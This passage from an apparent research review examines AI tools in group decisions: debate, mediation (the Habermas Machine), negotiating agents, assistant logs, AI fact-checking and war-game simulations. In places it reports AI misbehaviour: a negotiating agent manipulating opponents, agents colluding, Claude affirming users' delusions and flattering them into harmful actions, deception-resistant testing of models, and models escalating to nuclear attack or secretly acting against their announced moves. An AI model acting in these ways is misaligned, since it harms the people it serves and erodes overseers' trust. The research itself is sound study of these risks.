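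Developers express less concern in their overall assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties and notes that the company had judged a more capable model, Fable 5, to pose very low alignment risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Developers are judging their own products, partly with tests that a deceptive model would try to pass, which is one argument for outside audits of honesty.

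### Strategic and moral questions

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because accuracy couldn't be measured without them. The results therefore support using debate for the factual parts of a decision, especially when the AI has evidence that the judge lacks. In the restart decision, that would include whether a particular safeguard works. Researchers could also have AI systems debate short-term forecasts and score the judges once the outcomes are known.

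A method that works for code may not work for vaguer and more political subjects, so Forethought recommends experiments on which arguments, and which ways of splitting up a question, lead people towards the truth on those subjects. The COVID-19 study is a partial test on a politically divisive subject, and in it debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. But the researchers had selected claims that scientific papers could settle, and papers can rarely settle a disagreement about how China would respond to an American pause.

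It is unclear what would count as a successful debate on a moral question. Researchers could measure whether judges with opposing values end up closer together, but the judges might converge on a bad answer. In an earlier study of debates on subjective questions, Carro and colleagues found that AI debaters were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. That would be useful on a factual question if the AI's beliefs were accurate, but on a question such as how much risk a company may impose on the public, it could move the judge towards whatever view the model had picked up in training.

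## Experiments on group deliberation and negotiation

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains how two governments with excellent advisers can still fail to reach an agreement that both would prefer to conflict. His account also helps identify which disagreements an AI tool could resolve. So far, researchers have mostly tested such tools on volunteers discussing politics and on AI agents haggling over second-hand goods, where the problems Fearon described hardly arise.

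### Why informed parties fail to agree

Fearon asked why states sometimes go to war when a peaceful settlement would leave both better off. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The stronger state would win a war 60% of the time, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 in the fighting. The stronger state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and the weaker one 40 − 10 = 30, so both would do better with any division that gave the stronger state between 50 and 70. Because both sides suffer losses in a war, such a division exists whatever the odds of winning.

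One reason is private information. If the stronger state has a secret weapon and thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, it will demand at least 70. If its opponent doesn't know about the weapon and thinks the chance is only 50%, it will concede at most 60, so no division satisfies both. The stronger state could announce the weapon, but a state without one might make the same claim, and describing a real weapon could help the enemy counter it.

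Another reason is that states can't bind themselves to keep a promise. Suppose both sides agree about today's odds, but the stronger state's chance of winning will rise to 90% next year. It could then demand at least 80, whatever it had promised, leaving its opponent at most 20. The opponent can expect 30 from fighting now, so it fights, although both sides would prefer a permanent 60–40 split. Better forecasts wouldn't help, because both sides already know everything relevant. A laboratory that expects its rival's next model to give the rival a decisive lead is in a similar position to the weaker state.

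Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes AI mediators that could help parties negotiate when they hold private information. Each side would tell the mediator its true position in confidence, and the mediator would search for terms both could accept without revealing either position. Forethought acknowledges that the parties will sometimes still gain by lying to the mediator.

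In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation of an item, no set of rules can guarantee every mutually beneficial sale without an outside subsidy. If each valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the best possible rules produce a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 25 more than the seller does. These rules miss 44% of the mutually beneficial sales but capture 84% of the total possible gain, because the missed sales are the least valuable ones. A more intelligent mediator can't improve on this unless it has some way to check what the parties tell it.

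The commitment problem is harder for software to solve. AI might check whether a rival is complying with an agreement without exposing the rival's secrets, as a later section describes, but someone still has to penalize cheating.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Some groups fail to agree for the simpler reason that nobody has found wording most of them would accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator for this problem in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will come to agree if they reason together under ideal conditions.

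Each member of a group, usually of five people, spends five minutes privately writing an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts perhaps 32 candidate statements for the group. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote. The system uses the predicted rankings in a simulated election to decide what the group sees.

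The participants then rank the statements they receive and privately criticise the winner. The system drafts new statements that take account of the criticisms and holds another simulated election, and the group ranks the results. A round takes about 15 minutes, and the participants never talk to each other directly.

The voting rule has to handle near-duplicates, because the first model may draft the same idea several times. Suppose three of the five people prefer one compromise, drafted in three slightly different wordings, and the other two prefer a different compromise. If each person had one vote and the three each chose a different wording, the less popular compromise would win with two votes. The Habermas Machine instead compares the candidates in pairs, so each wording of the more popular compromise beats the less popular one by three to two.

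### What the 2024 experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement their group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44%.

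The AI's lead over the amateur mediators was modest. Its statements were also longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, although participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. Tessler and colleagues emphasized speed more, since the AI took seconds and the human mediators took several minutes.

The criticisms improved the statements. Participants preferred the revised version to the original about two-thirds of the time. To test whether this was just because they had put effort into it, the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people, in which some of the new statements ignored the criticisms. Groups ranked the statements that used the criticisms higher than those that ignored them.

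Groups were also less divided afterwards. The gap between the percentages of members on each side of a question grew by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five moves this gap by 40 points, so the result is equivalent to one person changing sides in every fifth discussion. When 372 other people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, their groups became no less divided.

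The AI may not have caused most of this convergence. Groups also converged in rounds where they had preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the benefit comes from having a mediator, human or AI, who hears everyone privately and then proposes wording. The researchers surveyed people immediately after the discussions, so some of the agreement may fade, as most of AI's effect on political opinions did in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

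The statements represented minority views fairly well. On average, 29% of a divided group held the minority view, and the first statements gave minority opinions about 29% of the weight. This rose to 36% in the statements revised after the criticisms. But people's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Finally, the researchers held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, small groups discussed the same nine questions. There was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

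Unlike most real citizens' assemblies, this one didn't hear from experts first. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, and *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes it as a tool for participants who are already informed. Participants who changed their views on prisons had received no information about them except what the system passed on from other members of the public. Their new views may have been wiser, but the experiment measured only how far participants agreed.

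### Whether agreement is the right aim

Several critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe, who points out that Habermas didn't want people to steer discussions towards consensus. On this view, a system named after him that searches for the most acceptable wording may undermine deliberation, because people deliberate partly to work out and defend their own positions.

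Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement. People may endorse it because it reports everyone's position fairly, and it can then inform a later decision. This is a reasonable defence of the text, but a weaker one of the simulated election, which selects for approval, because a vague statement often offends fewer people than a precise one.

Palomo Hernández makes a related point about choices hidden in the design. Suppose five people rate one statement 9, 9, 9, 9 and 1 out of 10, and all rate another 6. The first has the higher average and would win a vote by four to one. The second is better if the aim is to protect whoever is least satisfied. An earlier version of the Habermas Machine could use either standard. In a public consultation, whoever ran the software would probably choose between them, and few participants would know there had been a choice.

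The effect of a deliberation also depends on who holds power outside the software, because a company or a council can collect a statement that everyone accepts and then ignore it. In 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to influence AI. Moats and Ganguly (2025) argue in *Bringing AI participation down to scale* that the programme rested on shared assumptions that its participants rarely stated, and they encourage forms of participation that might start outside the technology industry.

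*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the authorities did listen. After public consultations with patients and experts, the United States adopted a new formula for allocating donated kidneys, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The process took 20 years. AI mediation would make the drafting much faster, but the time saved would depend on how much of those 20 years was spent on drafting.

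AI can also improve a political conversation without trying to produce agreement. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in each online argument an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, though neither changed position on the policy.

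### Representing several views at once

A group whose members can't all honestly sign one statement could publish several. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) develops a method for choosing them fairly. Suppose ten residents write down what they want for an empty site, and the council can publish five statements. Six want housing, two want a park and two want a clinic. If every statement had to win a majority vote, all five would be about housing.

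Fish and colleagues' method instead divides the ten residents evenly among the five statements, so each statement represents two people. A language model looks for the statement that some pair of residents would both rate most highly, assigns it to them, and repeats the process with the remaining residents. The council gets three statements about housing, one about a park and one about a clinic.

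The general guarantee covers n people and k statements. If one possible statement could satisfy every member of a group of n/k people to a certain degree, then at least one of them receives a statement that satisfies them that much. So the method can't leave both park supporters with a statement about housing. But the guarantee protects only one member of each such group, and it doesn't protect a lone resident who wants a theatre.

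It also assumes that the model can write the best statement and predict everyone's ratings. Tessler and colleagues warn that language models may be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. Those people would then have less influence, even though no one had decided they should.

For larger groups, Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, writing a statement of common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with groups of ten tables until one statement is left. People could inspect all 111 statements produced. But the seating plan would affect the result, much as constituency boundaries affect an election. If 100 people share an unusual view and sit one to a table, they are outnumbered nine to one at every table, whereas if they filled ten tables they would write ten of the first 100 statements.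 Nobody has shown yet that the method works at this scale.

Most of the follow-up work from 2025 and 2026 offers criticism or new designs, with little independent replication. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that human attention is now the main limit, because an AI can read thousands of opinions but people still have to write them and come back to respond. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would require the representatives to know what those people want.

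### Agents that bargain for people

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling an AI what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for them. Each person also ranked ten books, and the agent's ranking agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well, but the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

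*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) studied bargaining skill by inviting 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators, which then faced each other in around 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, so any gain for one side was a loss for the other. In the other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues.

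Friendly agents reached more deals, but on slightly worse terms. Assertive agents got better terms when they reached a deal. Friendliness can still lead to a higher average score. In a made-up example where failed negotiations score zero, an agent that closes 80% of its negotiations for 45 points each averages 36, and one that closes 60% for 55 points each averages 33.

One agent claimed more value than any other by manipulating its opponents into revealing their bargaining positions, but they rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with, so it didn't win the competition. The overall winner prepared at length before each negotiation, working out its priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top for both its own results and its opponents' satisfaction.

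These agents all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition couldn't test what happens when one side has a better model. Anthropic tested this in *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 employees told an AI which belongings they wanted to sell and what they might buy, and each got a $100 budget. Their agents then bargained without consulting them, and one bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

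Anthropic also ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of these runs, it randomly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

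The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, but with so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a real preference for Opus. Participants were also judging trades that never took place, and someone who had actually overpaid for a bike might have been more attentive.

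Other tests suggest the choice of model matters a lot. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models bargain with simulated suppliers. On its scale, where accepting the first quote scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 scored 0.60. Scores varied about four times as much between models as between types of supplier. When Anthropic re-ran the book market dozens of times, changing the model made more difference than changing the instructions.

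Anthropic's result seems to conflict with that of the MIT competition, where instructions determined the results. But the competition's entrants spent days refining their instructions, whereas Anthropic's employees mostly asked their agents to be nice or to bargain hard. A government could presumably give its agent very good instructions and might still be at a disadvantage against a government with a better model.

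Developers may choose to limit this advantage. *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Anthropic has been consulting law firms about how they defend a client without crushing the other side. A client might reasonably question whether an agent that holds back for the other side's sake is still fully working for them.

A deal that satisfies both agents can hurt everyone else. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports collusion among groups of the company's own agents. Forethought warns that good tools for making confidential agreements would also help price-fixers and people planning a coup.

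### Devil's advocates and groups that think alike

Within an organisation, too much agreement is often a greater danger than too little. Some groups ask one member to argue against the emerging consensus, but Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that a person playing this part stimulated less original thinking than someone who really disagreed. An AI given this role has the same disadvantage, since everybody knows it is playing a part. But unlike an employee, it doesn't risk losing a promotion by disagreeing with the boss.

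In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues gave groups a recommendation from one AI and had a second AI challenge either that recommendation or the majority's opinion. They found some evidence that challenging the recommendation helped groups follow good advice and reject bad advice. In a smaller study, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), Soohwan Lee and colleagues formed 12 groups, each with one junior and three senior members. When an AI supplied counterarguments, all members were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome, especially the junior ones. However, satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, and people in the flattery experiments were also satisfied.

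A devil's advocate can't help much if it shares the blind spots of the adviser it is criticising. More generally, AI can make a group's decisions worse even while improving each member's judgement. Suppose five officials each judge a question correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote will be right 84% of the time. If all five instead copy an AI that is right 75% of the time, each official becomes more accurate, but the group's accuracy falls to 75%.

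Real groups don't copy quite so faithfully, but the forecasting trial by Schoenegger and colleagues provided tentative evidence of the effect. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) similarly found that fiction writers who received story ideas from an AI wrote stories that readers liked better but that were more alike. Giving each member of a group a different model would help less than one might hope, because nine models can be worth about two independent votes.

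The same concern applies to AI mediators. If one company's model mediated most negotiations, any kind of conflict it handled badly would be handled badly in most negotiations where it came up.

### Talks between rivals

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had no secrets to protect, and they did not have to act on the statements they endorsed, such as one about prisons. The traders in Project Deal were colleagues who swapped goods face to face under their employer's rules. This arrangement dealt with the problem of getting people to keep their agreements before the AI agents started negotiating.

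Two laboratories negotiating a joint pause would face both of Fearon's problems. Each would want to know how close the other was to its next model, but would have reasons to hide or exaggerate its own progress. Either could also restart once the other had stopped. Their negotiators would answer to investors and governments who hadn't taken part in the discussion and might reject any agreement.

Two rivals would need a mediator that both could trust, but the companies with the best models are the rivals themselves. An American company's system would hardly seem neutral to China. Opponents would also have a strong motive to manipulate the mediator. In the MIT competition, the greediest agent used manipulation to get better terms in a negotiation over a chair. Forethought says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and it suggests starting with questions such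 as office temperature.

Each side could more safely use its own AI to prepare. The winning agent in that competition also prepared. Mediation might also help with technical wording. If laboratories wanted a common limit on capability, like the one Pachocki proposed, their engineers could privately criticise draft definitions until they found one they could all measure. The laboratories would then have to decide who measures capability and what happens to a laboratory that exceeds the limit.

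## Observations of deployed assistants and fact-checkers

Experimenters choose what participants ask an AI and usually know the right answer, whereas people outside experiments choose their own questions, often with their jobs, relationships or health at stake. Researchers have studied this everyday use through developers' logs, social media and hospital records. These sources cover far more people than any experiment but rarely include a control group.

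### What people ask

By mid-2025 about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a sample of their messages by topic. The sample contained 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of the study. Of these, 28.3% asked for practical guidance, 28.1% for help with writing and 21.3% for information. The share seeking information had grown from 14% to 24% by the end of the study period, according to the United Nations University.

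More than a third of "practical guidance" was tutoring and teaching, and much of the rest was about things like fitness plans and creative ideas, so the category covers much more than advice on decisions. The share of all messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025.

Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT creates economic value by supporting decisions, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. That is plausible, but they classified messages and didn't observe the decisions that followed. If a manager asks whether to hire a candidate, the log records her question and the reply, but not whether she hired the candidate, how the hire worked out, or what she would have done without asking.

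Even a record of outcomes could mislead, because people choose when to ask. Suppose that without AI advice, 30% of difficult hires and 10% of easy ones go wrong, and that managers consult the AI only about the difficult ones. If its advice cuts that 30% to 20%, hires made with AI will still go wrong twice as often as hires made without it. A developer could avoid this by giving randomly chosen users a different version of the assistant and asking users later what happened. Outsiders can't easily do the same, because the developer controls the assistant and holds the records.

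### Conversations that could mislead people

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's records of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give someone false beliefs, replace the person's moral judgements with the AI's, or lead the person to act against their own values. Transcripts seldom reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for these harms.

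A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each kind of potential harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, failing to correct a wrong statistic was mild, and confirming a user's delusion about a government plot was severe. For moderate and severe cases, Opus also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret.

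Severe potential for false beliefs was more common than severe potential for any of the other harms, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the harms, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

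The severe rate is a rough estimate. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus's ratings with people's and found that over 95% were within one level of each other, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale for measuring something so rare. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the reported figure. But the initial filter missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the true rate higher than reported.

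In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018%, that a user had acted against their own values. After Claude agreed with their suspicions, some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since someone who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

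In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations with signs that users had acted against their values received below-average ratings, probably because many of those users already regretted their actions. The higher ratings fit the experiments in which people preferred a flattering AI, though nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

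The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June. Claude may have become more agreeable, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or the kinds of conversations people rate may have changed. For example, if 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are risky and 400 are complaints about coding errors, a better model that halves the complaints would raise the risky share from 5% to 6.25%, even though the number of risky conversations stays the same.

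Sharma and colleagues also tested whether one of Anthropic's reward models favoured harmful replies. On 360 prompts written to invite such replies, picking the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of harmful ones much. The reward model was therefore less biased towards harmful replies than users' ratings were, but using it did little to reduce them.

The study counts ways a conversation could do harm, but it doesn't count the people Claude talked out of a false belief or a bad plan. Some users Claude agreed with might also have found agreement from a friend or an online forum. The results can therefore help developers find dangerous kinds of conversation, but they don't show whether Claude improves or worsens people's decisions overall. The researchers published their prompts so that other companies could run the same analysis on their own logs.

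### How Community Notes selects a note

Fact-checking on X (formerly Twitter) is easier for outsiders to study because much of the data is public. In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

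The algorithm predicts each rating as m + r + h + v × s. Here m is the average rating, r is how generous the rater usually is, h is the note's helpfulness score, v is the rater's viewpoint, and s is the note's slant. The algorithm infers the rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and in practice it closely matches political leaning. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings, and X displays notes whose h is high enough.

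In a simplified example, 80 left-leaning raters (v = −1) and 20 right-leaning raters (v = 1) judge two notes, with m and r both zero.

| | Helpful, left | Helpful, right | Helpful, everyone | Score (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 95% | 15% | 79% | 0.55 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.70 |

Note A is more popular, but the algorithm attributes much of its support to slant, so Note B gets the higher score. The real algorithm also pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings, which puts late notes at a disadvantage.

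Agreement across viewpoints doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both sides may share a mistake. Still, *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. It also cites evidence that reposts fall by 46% after a note appears. Both findings are about notes written before X allowed AI writers.

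### Notes written by AI

X has let outside developers run AI writers for Community Notes since September 2, 2025. A new AI writer must first pass automated checks on 50 practice notes, such as having working links in at least 95% of them. Its daily limit then depends on the share of its notes rated helpful minus the share rated unhelpful. A difference of 10 percentage points allows 50 notes a day, and 20 points allows 500. X tells raters which notes are AI-written, and human ratings still decide which ones appear. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a hybrid that X added in February 2026, in which its chatbot, Grok, drafts a note and volunteers suggest changes.

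In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) built their own AI writer and ran it for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Displayed on X | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Critical ratings that called the note unnecessary | 36.6% | 25.7% |
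| Critical ratings that called the note incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

X displayed fewer of the AI notes, but the AI notes usually arrived later because AI writers could work only on posts that enough users had already flagged. When Li and Bakker used only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Raters thought the AI notes had better sources and less biased language. They were about equally likely to call AI and human notes incorrect, so the AI notes' advantage was apparently more in sourcing and tone than in accuracy. The AI writers also tended to correct posts that were meant as jokes.

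Columbia Journalism Review found that raters judged AI-written notes helpful about as often as human-written ones overall, but that quality varied a lot between bots.

By June 2026, one AI writer was producing 52% of the notes X displayed. SpaceXAI, which runs X and develops Grok, operates this writer and employs Miller and colleagues. The writer used only 22% of the volunteers' ratings, which works out to about a quarter as many ratings per successful note as other writers needed. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) similarly estimates 304 ratings per successful AI note and 908 per human one. Part of the difference comes from choosing posts that are likely to get a helpful note and from deleting weak notes after as few as three ratings.

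SpaceXAI trains one of the models in its note writer on what raters have found helpful, much as developers train chatbots on users' approval. Flattery should be harder here because a note has to please people who disagree with each other. But one system writes half of the displayed notes, which carries the same risk as having one company's model mediate most negotiations.

Miller and colleagues describe AI notes as an addition to human ones. The number of displayed notes per day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026, and 42% of posts with a displayed note had no human proposal. But someone might have written a note on those posts if the AI hadn't written one first. If the June share still held in September, people were writing at most 48% of the larger total, or about 89% of what they wrote a year earlier, a fall of at least 11%. AI may not have caused the fall, since Indicator,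 a publication that covers online deception, reports that the programme was already declining gently.

### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Many people on X skip Community Notes and instead tag the chatbot Grok in a reply, often asking "is this true?" Grok usually answers publicly within seconds. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025 and found that 17.8% were requests to verify something. About three-quarters of users called on Grok only once, and most answers were seen by few people besides the user who asked.

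*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to check in January and February 2026. X displayed a Community Note on only 3.3% of them. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it called 51.4% true. Community Notes can't help someone who wrongly doubts a true post, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading, even though volunteers had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the sample.

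The 51.4% figure is Grok's opinion, and the answers gave users little help in checking it. Only 30.4% of the answers named a source or included a link, and most of the others referred vaguely to reports or searches.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, compared such answers with human judgements. They collected about 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity, an AI search tool, from February to September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time. Versions of Grok that developers can access directly did better than the one answering on X. In a later version of the study with 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, the gap had almost closed, at 57.9% for Grok and 59.3% for the fact-checkers. Because the fact-checkers disagreed with each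 other on about two posts in five, these figures are better evidence of how hard the posts were to judge than of how often Grok was right.

A test of newer chatbots had less favorable results. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported that nearly 36% of answers about elections from four leading chatbots contained a factual error. The researchers chose the questions themselves, so the error rate on questions voters actually ask could be quite different.

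*@Grok Is This True?* reports that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true of Perplexity. When both chatbots checked the same post, one called it true and the other false 13.6% of the time. Users from both parties queried posts by Republicans more often, and both chatbots rated those posts inaccurate more often. Because users chose which posts to query, these results don't show how many of each party's posts are false.

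In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, the same researchers found that reading an AI fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a verdict when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

The experiment provides a comparison that the public record lacks. On X, researchers can see a user's request and Grok's answer, but not what the user believed before or afterwards. Wack and Warren used an AI to classify the requests, and it counted 24.4% of them as rhetorical or as containing no question, often because the user was mocking whoever wrote the post.

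Grok may also have drawn people away from Community Notes. According to Indicator, a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that note-writing, ratings and requests all fell below the levels projected from the programme's earlier trend in the three months after Grok's launch. This comparison can't separate Grok's effect from that of other changes on X that spring. If the effect is real, users who ask Grok benefit quickly, but everyone else sees fewer notes than they otherwise would have.

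### Doctors after AI arrives

Employers rarely measure what professionals can still do without AI, but colonoscopy is an exception. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer, and hospitals track the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor finds at least one, called the adenoma detection rate. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the video during the examination.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. All 19 doctors were experienced. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured factors.

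One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI to catch what they missed. But the study had no control group, so changes in the patients, the season or the doctors' workload could also explain the decline. A better comparison would include similar hospitals that hadn't yet introduced AI. If their detection rate had fallen by four points over the same months, only two points of the Polish decline could be attributed to AI. The interval also matches a calculation that treats all 1,443 examinations as independent. Since only 19 doctors performed them, the real uncertainty is probably larger. The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

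Even if the whole decline is real, AI might still improve care. In a Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, doctors using AI found adenomas in 59.1% of patients, compared with 46.6% for doctors without it, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. If a hospital gained that much whenever it used AI and lost six points whenever it didn't, its overall detection rate would rise as long as it used AI in more than about a third of examinations.

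This calculation is very rough because the two studies covered different countries and patients. It also assumes that doctors who are used to AI benefit from it as much as those in the Danish trial did. If they look less carefully even when the AI is on, the gain would be smaller, and the hospital would have to use AI more often for the gains to offset the losses.

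## Crisis simulations and reports from governments and companies

Researchers can't observe a government facing the same nuclear crisis both with and without an AI adviser, so they have put language models in simulated crises. Governments and companies have also described some of their own uses of AI. This evidence is the closest to decisions like the August restart. But the simulated crises have no right answers to score against, and governments and companies rarely report what people would have decided without AI.

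### The first war games

In many of these simulations, a model plays a country's leader. If it were only an adviser, a person would still have to approve its suggestions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) considered advice the more likely use, but warned that officials overloaded with information might start carrying out a model's suggestions with little thought, which would in effect leave the model making the decisions.

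In one war game, each of five language models played all eight invented countries in separate runs of 14 simulated days. Each day, the countries chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, even when no country had attacked another, and none de-escalated significantly afterwards. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. But about 7% of the actions chosen by a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training were nuclear attacks, one of which it explained with "We have it! Let's use it." If training makes that much difference, results from 2023 models are a poor guide to how current models would behave.

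*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and national security experts responded to a simulated confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The 214 experts played in 48 teams, and the models then simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The more capable models were less like the experts, but that doesn't make them worse, because the game had no best answer.

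The simulated discussions were less convincing than the choices. Lamparth and colleagues describe a "farcical harmony" among the players, and it made no significant difference whether the instructions described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Real advisers argue partly because they differ, so one model simulating a whole meeting is a poor replacement for them.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models on four exercises written for university students, on subjects such as Greenland and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% of the time in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so picking at random would match the students 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. However, each country apparently had only one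 group of students, and a second group might have disagreed with the first as much as the models did.

The models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round, but the models' written reasons were mostly about stability, cooperation and reducing risk. An official who read the reasons and skimmed the recommended action could easily think the advice was milder than it was.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

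*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most alarming results. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one, which could be different. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

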